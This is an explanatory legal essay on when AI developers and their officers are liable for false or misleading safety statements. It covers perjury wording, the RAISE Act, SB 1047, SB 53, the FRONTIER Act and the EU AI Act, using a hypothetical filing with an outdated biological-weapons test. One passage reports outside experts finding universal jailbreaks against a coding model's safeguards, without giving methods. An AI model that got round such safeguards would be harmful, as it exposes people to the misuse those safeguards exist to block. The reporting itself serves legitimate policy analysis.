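# Liability of Companies and Their Officers for Certified Safety Statements about AI Systems

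## The question and the legal terms it turns on

The law on liability for safety statements applies when a company, or an executive who speaks for it, gives a government or the public false information about the dangers of an AI system. A safety statement here is any written claim about an AI system's dangers, tests or safeguards. Large developers began publishing these statements voluntarily, but governments increasingly require them, mostly from frontier developers. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models with more computing power than a statutory threshold, usually 10^26 operations.

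The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write and follow a frontier AI framework, meaning its own published procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The Act bars "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, where "material" means capable of influencing the recipient's decision. California requires an identical framework and report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

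Suppose that, five days before a release, the chief technology officer (CTO) at such a company is asked to sign a filing that goes to a government office. The company's framework lists twelve tests for dangerous capabilities. The company ran eleven of them on the finished model. It ran the twelfth, which measures how much help the model gives with biological weapons, only on a version from three weeks earlier, and an engineer recorded this in an internal ticket. The summary that reached the CTO shows a tick beside all twelve tests.

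The RAISE Act's rules on transparency, incident reporting and penalties do not require that signature. Large developers must also file a separate disclosure of their owners and contacts in the form that the state's new AI office prescribes, and the office could require a signature there. Some other laws and bills name the executive who must sign.

### Four sample sentences

What the CTO risks depends heavily on what the filing says. Four sentences cover most of the range:

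- (A) "the tests in our framework were run before release"
- (B) "we complied with our framework"
- (C) "the model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk"
- (D) "our safeguards will prevent misuse"

Sentence (A) is about past events, so test logs should mostly settle whether it is true. The twelfth test complicates this. All twelve tests ran before release, so (A) is arguably true word for word, but a reader would assume that they all ran on the model the company released.

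Sentence (B) is much broader. The RAISE Act requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside assessors, and the risks of the company's internal use of its models. An officer who signs (B) therefore vouches for the work of departments she may not know firsthand.

Statement (C) is a judgement, while the statements before it report events. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The word "unreasonable" does not come from the Act, which sets no numerical threshold for it. Two competent evaluators could read the same twelve results and honestly disagree about (C).

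Sentence (D) is a forecast about people the company has never met. Read literally, one successful misuse would prove it wrong.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, draws a related distinction. It reserves "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or results already obtained is truthful, and "validation" for confirming only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Sentences (A) and (B) fit verification reasonably well, while (D) can at best be validated. Sentences (C) and (D) are closest to what the public wants to know, but they are also the hardest to prove false.

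### Who is speaking

The same content can reach a government in several forms, and the form affects who is responsible for it. Here is sentence (A) in each form.

| Form | Who speaks | How sentence (A) might appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The company, with nobody's signature | A line in a published model description reporting that the tests ran |
| Attestation | A named person | "I reviewed the test records, and they show that the tests ran" |
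| Certification by the company | The company, through an authorised representative | "The company certifies that the tests ran" |
| Certification by a named officer | The officer personally | "I, the chief technology officer, certify that the tests ran" |
| Certification by an outsider | An independent auditor or laboratory | "We examined the company's records and certify that the tests ran" |

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that specified work was done or that filed information is correct. A certification is a signed statement, meant for an authority to rely on, that something is true or meets a standard. The two are almost the same for (A) but differ for (C). The CTO could attest that her evaluation team carried out its assessment and concluded that the risk was not unreasonable. That attestation would be false if the team had not done this work, but it would still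 be true if the team's conclusion was wrong. If she certifies (C) itself, she also vouches for the conclusion.

Standards bodies use these words differently, which causes confusion when engineers and lawyers draft a filing together. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "attestation" is the general term for a statement that something meets its requirements. A company's statement about its own product is a "declaration", and only an independent third party can issue a "certification". IEC's *first-party attestation* deprecates the term "self-certification". Legislators have not adopted this usage, and companies and officers routinely "certify" things to governments.

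One rule from the ISO/IEC definitions is useful here. An outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control counts as part of the company for this purpose. A statement is therefore not independent just because it appears on a testing firm's letterhead.

In practice, a statement is easier to tie to the CTO when she personally certifies it than when it appears in a disclosure. A dozen people may have worked on an unsigned line in a model description, and an investigator has to reconstruct who wrote it and what each of them knew. A signature ties the CTO to a specific statement on a specific date, but it does not show that she knew the statement was false.

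### What an oath adds

The Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* defines an oath as "a promise to tell the truth". An affidavit is a written statement of facts that its maker confirms by oath before a notary or a court officer. Few regulatory filings are sworn this way, because US law allows a simpler alternative. Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, an unsworn written statement can generally replace a sworn one required by federal law, "with like force and effect", if its maker signs it, dates it and declares it true under penalty of perjury. Congress added this rule in 1976. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived guide for prosecutors, confirms that the government can prosecute false declarations of this kind as perjury.

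FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1746* reproduces the federal form, which lets the signer "declare (or certify, verify, or state)" under penalty of perjury that the contents are true. The legal weight comes from the words "under penalty of perjury", whichever verb the signer uses. Without those words, a page headed "Certification" is not equivalent to an oath. A page that includes them may well be, even if it is headed "Statement". At least in California, the signature can be electronic. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1633.11*, an electronic signature can satisfy a requirement to sign under penalty of perjury in a transaction, so a declaration in an online filing portal could have the same legal effect as a sworn page.

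If the CTO's signature line includes those words, a knowingly false statement above it can be perjury. The words also make it harder for a signer to claim later that she thought the page was a formality. They have a psychological purpose too. California's rule on courtroom oaths, in Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 2094*, allows a judge to change the standard wording in a manner "calculated to awaken the person's conscience".

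The words do not turn an honest mistake into a crime. If the CTO believed the twelve ticks, she was mistaken but did not knowingly lie. A lie can still be a crime if the words are left out, because a separate federal offence covers knowing and wilful false statements to the government, with or without an oath.

### Civil, administrative and criminal liability

A false filing can lead to three sorts of proceeding, and they can run side by side.

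In a civil case, a private party or a government sues in court, usually for money. Private claims often rest on a tort, a breach of a duty the law imposes towards another person. A plaintiff who wins receives damages as compensation. Governments can also sue for penalties. The RAISE Act lets New York's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. False statements count as violations. For a company at the Act's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17. The Act does not give private parties a right to sue over violations, but it does not affect their rights under other laws.

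In an administrative case, an agency imposes the penalty itself, without first going to court. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state's AI office may do this for the ownership-and-contacts filing. After notice and a hearing, the office may charge a developer $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file or fails to correct false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which is unlikely to be a significant expense for a company of this size.

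Only a criminal case can end in prison. A prosecutor brings the case, and the accused faces a conviction as well as a sentence. The Justice Department's glossary defines a felony as a crime that carries a penalty of more than a year in prison.

The amount of proof required also differs. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a fact is more likely than not (the "preponderance of the evidence"), which LSU Law's *Standard of Proof* equates with 51%. US agencies usually apply the same standard in their own hearings. Some civil claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, which Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* describes as proof that the fact is substantially more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts have not agreed on a percentage for this standard, but it is far above 51%. UK courts also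 require much more proof in criminal cases than in civil ones and, as The Open University's *Different levels of proof* notes, generally put the burden on whoever starts the case.

The difference between these standards can determine the outcome of a case against the CTO. Suppose the engineer emailed her the ticket about the twelfth test two days before she signed, and nobody can establish whether she opened the message. Jurors who think it 70% likely that she read it should find that she knew in a civil case, but should acquit her in a criminal trial.

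### The company and the officer

A company can act only through people, and lawyers long doubted that it could commit a crime. One old objection was that a corporation "has no soul" and so cannot have wicked intent. US law now avoids this problem through respondeat superior, a doctrine that began in tort law and makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. According to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a company is criminally liable for an employee's illegal act if the act fell within the scope of the employee's duties and the employee intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

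This standard is easy to meet. Suppose a test manager knew that the twelfth test was out of date and ticked the box anyway to protect the launch date. Reporting test results is the manager's job, and the launch benefits the company. If the false tick is a federal crime, the company can be guilty of it too, even if the manager also wanted a bonus. *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview by the Congressional Research Service, notes that the company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. The employee's rank generally doesn't matter under federal law, but many states have narrower rules and may require misconduct by senior management.

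The case is harder, and probably more realistic for a large company, if the engineer knows about the old test but never sees the filing. A colleague in another department drafts sentence (A) in good faith from the summary table, so no one employee both knows the truth and makes the statement. According to the Congressional Research Service, whether a court may combine what several employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge is less certain than the basic rule.

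A convicted company can face fines, probation, orders to repay victims, confiscation of property and exclusion from certain kinds of business, but it cannot go to jail.

Respondeat superior makes a company liable for its employees' conduct, but it does not make officers liable for the company's. The CTO is not guilty merely because her employer is guilty or because the test manager reports to her. She is liable for crimes she commits, orders, knowingly helps with or conspires to commit. The main exception is the responsible officer doctrine in US food and drug law, which allows courts to convict an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and did not, without proof that she knew of it. The Congressional Research Service calls this the least common way for an official to become liable for other people's misconduct.

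This is why the signature matters. By signing, the CTO makes the statement her own act, and the dispute is then about what she knew. Without her signature, a prosecutor who wants to charge her over sentence (A) must first show that she took part in making the company's statement.

A company's liability is separate from that of its officers. The RAISE Act defines "person" to include individuals, but its penalties for false statements apply to the "large frontier developer", which on the natural reading is the business that trained the model and not an employee who signed for it. The CTO could be personally liable only under some other law. Conversely, executives can still be liable after their company settles. Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to evaluate individuals separately whatever happens to the company, and to release them as part of a corporate deal only in extraordinary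 circumstances. The policy is internal guidance, and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Which government

The phrase "state authority" can mean an agency of one of the fifty US states, such as New York's AI office, or a government body anywhere. Which one is meant affects which criminal law applies to a false statement. The main federal false-statement offence, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, carries up to five years in prison in ordinary cases, but it applies only to matters within the jurisdiction of "the Government of the United States". A lie in a filing that goes only to New York's office would ordinarily fall under New York's criminal statutes, and a lie to a British regulator under British ones.

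The RAISE Act allows New York's office to accept certain federal incident reports in place of state reports. A developer that chooses this route sends its report to the federal authorities and a copy to New York at the same time, so a single false paragraph could break both federal and state law. It is less clear what happens when a developer files only with New York and the office then passes the report to a federal agency, as the Act permits.

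The perjury wording also depends on which government's law applies. The federal form works for matters under federal law. California has its own form, which FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure* sets out. A CTO who signs a California declaration outside the state has to add that she does so "under the laws of the State of California".

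## What AI laws require companies and officers to state

One version of SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required a senior officer of every large AI developer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had followed the bill's safety rules. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill in September. California and New York have since passed frontier AI laws that forbid companies from making false statements but do not require an officer to sign the company's statements. California's privacy rules do require an executive to sign a sworn statement, but its scope is much narrower.

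### SB 1047 and its certification clause

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, and the sworn statement it required from developers changed too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in April, describes an early version. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone create a weapon that causes mass casualties, or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and give its reasons.

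This was a demanding statement to swear to, because the model did not exist yet. It combined a judgement about risk, like sentence (C), with a forecast, like sentence (D). However, a developer that got the determination wrong in good faith still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

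The bill required developers that could not make the determination to put safeguards in place instead and to certify their compliance every year. The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer had to sign the certification.

By June 5 the bill contained three certifications under penalty of perjury, as the text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows:

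- Before training, a developer that claimed an exemption from the main duties had to certify its grounds.
- Within 30 days of launch, a developer had to certify compliance and supply the methods and results of its capability tests.
- Every year, a developer without an exemption had to certify compliance again, over the signature of its CTO or someone more senior.

The June version also relaxed the test for an exemption. The developer now needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous, and the bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

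The annual filing had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the results of tests for them. It also had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm even if everyone followed it. This assessment would have helped a careful officer, because if she had written down the weaknesses she knew of, it would have been hard to accuse her later of swearing that there were none.

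By July 3 the California Legislature had dropped the exemption but kept the annual certification. The officer had to certify "compliance with the requirements of this section". This covered much more than sentence (B), the claim that the company followed its framework, although it sounds similar. Some of the section's requirements were easy to check, such as having a way to shut the model down promptly and giving the state a copy of the safety protocol. But the section also prohibited the developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it could cause or enable critical harm. An officer who certified compliance with the whole section was therefore also certifying (C), even if the form never mentioned risk.

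Some opponents argued that a developer could go to jail for a mere mistake in such a filing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* disputes this claim. As with federal perjury, the signer would have had to know that the statement was false to be guilty.

### The August 2024 change and the veto

On August 15 the bill passed its last Assembly committee by 11 votes to 3, with amendments that removed the perjury clause. Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The certification became a "statement of compliance", which would go to the attorney general because the amendments also dropped the proposed regulator. According to Calvin, the bill now created "no new criminal liability", but existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still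 applied to the statements. A knowingly false statement could therefore still have been a crime, though under a general law not written for AI.

The version that the California Legislature finally passed still required the CTO or a more senior officer to sign the statement. Unlike the June version, it also required the statement to describe how the officer had verified compliance, list the materials she reviewed and the testing behind the statement, and give contact details for any outsiders she relied on.

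Under this requirement, the CTO with the twelve ticks would have had to write that she reviewed a summary table or falsely claim that she had looked at the test records. If she had told the truth, a reader at the attorney general's office could have seen immediately how thin her check was and asked for the records. The perjury clause might have frightened her into checking more carefully, but it would not have shown how carefully she had checked.

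The amendments also narrowed the civil penalties, which may have been the bigger concession. Under the June text, a court could fine a developer for a first violation up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill covered only models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation was always above $10 million. The final text kept these percentages but applied them only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A false statement of compliance that led to none of these would have carried no civil penalty under the bill, although the attorney general could still have sued for an injunction.

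The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he praised the state's AI industry, which by his count included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

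### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. The legislature tried to implement them in SB 53, also by Wiener, which became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Developers may decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but the law requires them to describe what they do.

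*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires large frontier developers to make four main kinds of safety statement. They must publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report for each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

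No officer has to sign any of these. SB 53 relies instead on a ban on false statements, which has two parts:

- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about how it implements its framework or whether it complies with it.

The ban covers most of the sample sentences. Sentence (B), "we complied with our framework", is about compliance, (C) is about catastrophic risk, and (D) is about managing that risk. Sentence (A), on whether the tests ran, could fall under either part of the ban. As worded, the ban also extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so a company could break it in a blog post, a letter to a customer or testimony to a legislature.

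SB 53 excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so a developer can break the law without anyone having lied. In the example, whoever drafted the report from the summary table honestly believed that all twelve tests had run on the finished model, which helps show good faith. But the company's own ticket system recorded that one of them had not, and the state could argue that a reasonable company would have checked before publishing.

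Legislators added the good-faith exception late, when they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns after it had already passed the Assembly committee once, by 10 votes to 0. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosures, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

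The final maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, compared with about 2% under the original maximum. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%. The limit applies to each violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations when the same false sentence appears in a framework, a transparency report and four quarterly summaries. Even if a court counted all six, the maximum would be $6 million. A fine of that size is unlikely to change a large company's behaviour by itself, though the publicity and any lawsuits that followed might.

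Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. The first part of the ban also applies to smaller companies that train frontier models, but SB 53 sets no penalty for their violations.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions could affect officers more than its fines do. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Under this rule, an officer accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. If the engineer who wrote the ticket about the twelfth test also used this channel, the company's leaders should have the information within three months. It would then be difficult for them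 to claim ignorance if they repeated the statement in the next filing.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act's false-statement ban and good-faith exception use nearly the same words as California's, but developers have less time to report incidents. The New York State Senate's text gives them 72 hours from when they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. A report written that quickly is more likely to contain errors. The Act lets developers file an amended report when they discover more, and the good-faith exception should protect a reasonable first account that turns out to be wrong.

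The Act has the same gap for smaller companies as SB 53. Section 1421(4) prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but section 1427, which sets the penalties, covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would break New York law if it published a false claim about biological weapons, but the attorney general could not use section 1427 to fine it. The state would have to use another law, such as one against fraud, which the Act leaves in place.

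The rule for registration details is stricter about errors. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless its ownership-and-contacts disclosure is on file and up to date. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. A developer that submits false information and fails to correct it faces the daily $1,000 penalty, whether or not the error is material. The good-faith exception excuses honest and reasonable mistakes only in the safety statements covered by section 1421(4), such as a statement about a weapons test. A company could therefore in principle be penalised for an honest mistake about a former shareholder, though it can stop the daily penalty by correcting the entry.

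The AI office can make rules to implement the Act, and may consider further reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The Act does not mention certification by officers, so it is unclear whether the office could make a rule requiring them to certify safety documents. If it did, a developer would probably challenge the rule in court.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a requirement for independent audits.

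### The sworn attestation in California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulations are one example of rules that require a sworn statement by an executive, though they do not deal with catastrophic risk. They apply to businesses that use personal information in ways that pose a significant privacy risk, such as using automated technology to make important decisions about, for example, people's jobs, loans or housing. A business must carry out a risk assessment for each of these activities and then file information about the assessments with the California Privacy Protection Agency. The first filings, for assessments from 2026 and 2027, are due on April 1, 2028.

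Section 7157 of the regulations sets out who must file and what that person must say. The filer must belong to the business's executive management team, be directly responsible for its compliance with the risk-assessment rules, and know enough about the assessments to provide accurate information. SB 1047 based eligibility to sign on rank, so a chief executive who knew little about the tests could have signed instead of the CTO. Because the privacy rules require the signer to know about the assessments, a later claim of ignorance would be less convincing.

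The executive attests that the business conducted the required risk assessments during the period and declares under penalty of perjury that the information in the filing is true and correct. The filing contains fairly basic information, including the number of assessments, the activities they covered and the types of personal information involved. The business must submit the assessments themselves only if the agency or the attorney general asks for them, and it then has 30 days to do so.

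The officer swears to something close to sentence (A), that the work took place and the facts in the filing are correct. She does not swear that the technology is safe, that the benefits of using it outweigh the risks to privacy, or that the assessments reached the right conclusions. If the business reports twelve assessments and she knows it carried out only eleven, she has a serious problem because she has knowingly sworn to a false statement. If it carried out all twelve but one badly underestimated a risk, her statement can still be true.

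This makes the oath much easier to enforce than the one in the July version of SB 1047. An investigator can count assessments and check their dates, but would struggle to prove that an officer did not believe a risk was reasonable. However, the oath does not cover whether the risks are reasonable, which is what the public cares about most. A business could satisfy it with poor assessments, and their quality might go unnoticed unless someone asked to read them.

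### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Like the state laws, the bill would require published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of them. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

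The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bans false statements more narrowly than California does, in two ways. The ban covers only transparency reports, so a false claim in a framework or a press interview would not violate it. It also applies only if the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression about a subject that the report must cover.

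The phrase "false impression" would help the government with sentence (A), which misleads readers about the twelfth test even if it is literally true. The word "knowingly" would make the case harder, because in the example the engineer knew about the old test and the person who drafted the report did not. The government might have to persuade a court to combine what different employees knew, and the law on this is unsettled. California and New York would not have that difficulty, since their bans do not require knowledge. The federal bill also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little, because few knowingly inaccurate statements would qualify.

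The bill's penalties could be much higher than the states'. A developer of any size could face up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate one. The maximum for a false sentence on a company's website could reach $30 million after 30 days and $365 million after a year. These totals depend on how courts read the ban. A company could argue that it "makes" a statement only on the day it is published, so the violation ends that day. The government would reply that the false impression lasts as long as the page stays up. The bill does not specify whether the violation continues during that time.

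The bill would also penalize a developer $10,000 for each day of noncompliance if its registration statement contained false information, ten times New York's rate. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to report how they responded to outside assessments of their safety work. A material misrepresentation or omission in one of these reports would carry the same penalty of up to $1 million a day. This provision does not contain the word "knowingly", and the good-faith exception does not cover it.

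The bill requires the outside auditors and verifiers to sign and certify, but it does not require a signature from any of the developer's officers.

It does provide for prison, but for violating an emergency order rather than for making a false statement. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violates the order, or wilfully directs someone else to do so, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. There is also a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, which again accrues daily. An officer who tells her engineers to keep running a suspended model could therefore face up to ten years in prison even if she never said anything false. If she stops the model but lies in a transparency report, this offence does not apply. An officer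 who lies to the department, for example by writing that the model is off when it is still running, could still be prosecuted under the general federal false-statement law.

The bill could also weaken the state laws. It would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The false-statement bans in SB 53 and the RAISE Act appear to be covered, although a state could argue that existing obligations are not "new". Laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud and perjury, would remain in force. If the federal ban replaced the state ones, a developer that carelessly published a false safety claim would no longer break any AI-specific rule, because the federal ban applies only if the developer knows the claim is false.

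### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to draw up a signed declaration of conformity before selling the system. The declaration states that the system meets the Act's requirements. It also includes the signatory's name and position and the party on whose behalf they sign. The provider must keep the declaration available to national authorities for ten years. European product law has long required similar declarations for machinery and toys.

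The declaration also states that the provider alone is responsible for issuing it. An individual signs it, but the Act's duties and fines fall on the provider, which is normally a company. If the system does not meet the requirements, the provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not make the signer liable for a false declaration, although a member state's own criminal law might.

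A company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Developers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models, do not sign a declaration of conformity. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, compared with up to $1 million for the same negligent error in a California transparency report.

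### The requirements compared

| Law or bill | Statement and recipient | Officer's signature | What is unlawful | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, June 2024 text (never law) | Yearly certification of compliance, to a new state regulator | CTO or more senior, under penalty of perjury | A knowing falsehood (perjury); any breach of the safety rules (civil) | Perjury sentence; 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
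| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Yearly statement of compliance, to the attorney general | CTO or more senior, without perjury | Breach of the safety rules; false documents under existing law | Same percentages, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Framework and reports, to the public and the state | None | Materially false or misleading statements, unless reasonable and in good faith | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
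| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework and reports, to the public and the state | None | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| RAISE Act registration | Owners and contacts, to the state's AI office | None in the Act | False information | $1,000 a day |
| California privacy rules (first filings April 2028) | Facts about completed risk assessments, to the privacy agency | Responsible executive, under penalty of perjury | A knowing falsehood | Perjury sentence |
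| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Transparency report, to the public | None | Knowingly inaccurate statements or false impressions | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Declaration of conformity, kept for authorities | Named signer, on the provider's behalf | Failure to meet the requirements | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Information for the European Commission | None | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, intentional or negligent | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

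## When a statement about AI safety is false

A statement is false if what it asserts is not so. It is misleading if it gives a reasonable reader a wrong belief, even if every word is accurate. Perjury covers only false statements, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act also ban misleading ones, so a company can break these laws with a statement that would not support a perjury charge.

### Literal truth

The leading case on literally true answers is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath in his company's bankruptcy. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston replied that "the company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich". This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal Swiss account, when he had kept one for nearly five years.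 The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his perjury conviction, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness means to mislead, because the lawyer can ask a follow-up question.

The Court applied similar reasoning to a false-statement law in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, had taken three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. He told the people collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Court held that a law against "false" statements does not cover statements that are misleading but true. It noted that many other laws expressly ban misleading statements. It also said that context affects what a statement means, and left a lower court to decide whether Thompson's statement was false.

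Sentence (A), "the tests in our framework were run before release", would probably not support a perjury conviction, since all twelve tests did run. The CTO should not rely on this, though, because a prosecutor could argue that in a filing about a particular model, "the tests were run" means they were run on that model. *Bronston* also applies less well to a written filing than to live testimony, because no lawyer is present to ask a follow-up question. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, literal truth is not a defence.

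Something similar may have happened at Google. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes an exchange between Google and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If she is right, the spokesperson's first answer was false as well as misleading.

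An extra clause can often prevent this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes attempts by outside experts to defeat one of the model's safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that the experts worked with earlier models and that a newer one might change some results, though probably not by much. The CTO could add that the twelfth test ran on a version from three weeks before release.

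### Opinions and predictions

Sentence (C), "the model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk", is a judgement, so there may be no fact that directly proves it wrong. The closest guidance comes from a securities case, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks, and investors argued the statement was false.

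The Supreme Court held that an opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. But readers should not assume that every fact supports an opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company would not necessarily mislead anyone by leaving out the doubts.

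By this standard, (C) is false if the CTO thinks the risk is unreasonable. It may be misleading if she does not mention that nobody ran the biological weapons test on the finished model, because a reader would expect her judgement to rest on such a test. It is probably not misleading if she does not mention that one of her seven evaluators disagreed with the other six.

*Omnicare* does not automatically apply to the AI laws. The securities statute in that case expressly bans omitting facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act just use the word "misleading". Courts would probably reach the same result under the AI laws, since a half-truth is the most familiar kind of misleading statement, but they have not decided this yet.

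Similarly, a prediction such as sentence (D), "our safeguards will prevent misuse", is not a lie just because someone later misuses the model. It is a problem if the speaker doesn't believe it or has evidence that it is unrealistic. OpenAI had plenty of such evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its outside experts spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around a safeguard across many different requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests when allowed up to 200 attempts per request.

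OpenAI acknowledged that such defences are never completely robust and that bad actors might gain trusted access, but judged that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. It published much of the contrary evidence alongside that judgement and did not claim anything like (D). An officer who had the same results but signed (D) without qualification would be in a much weaker position.

### Ambiguous rules and the Midas Project's complaint

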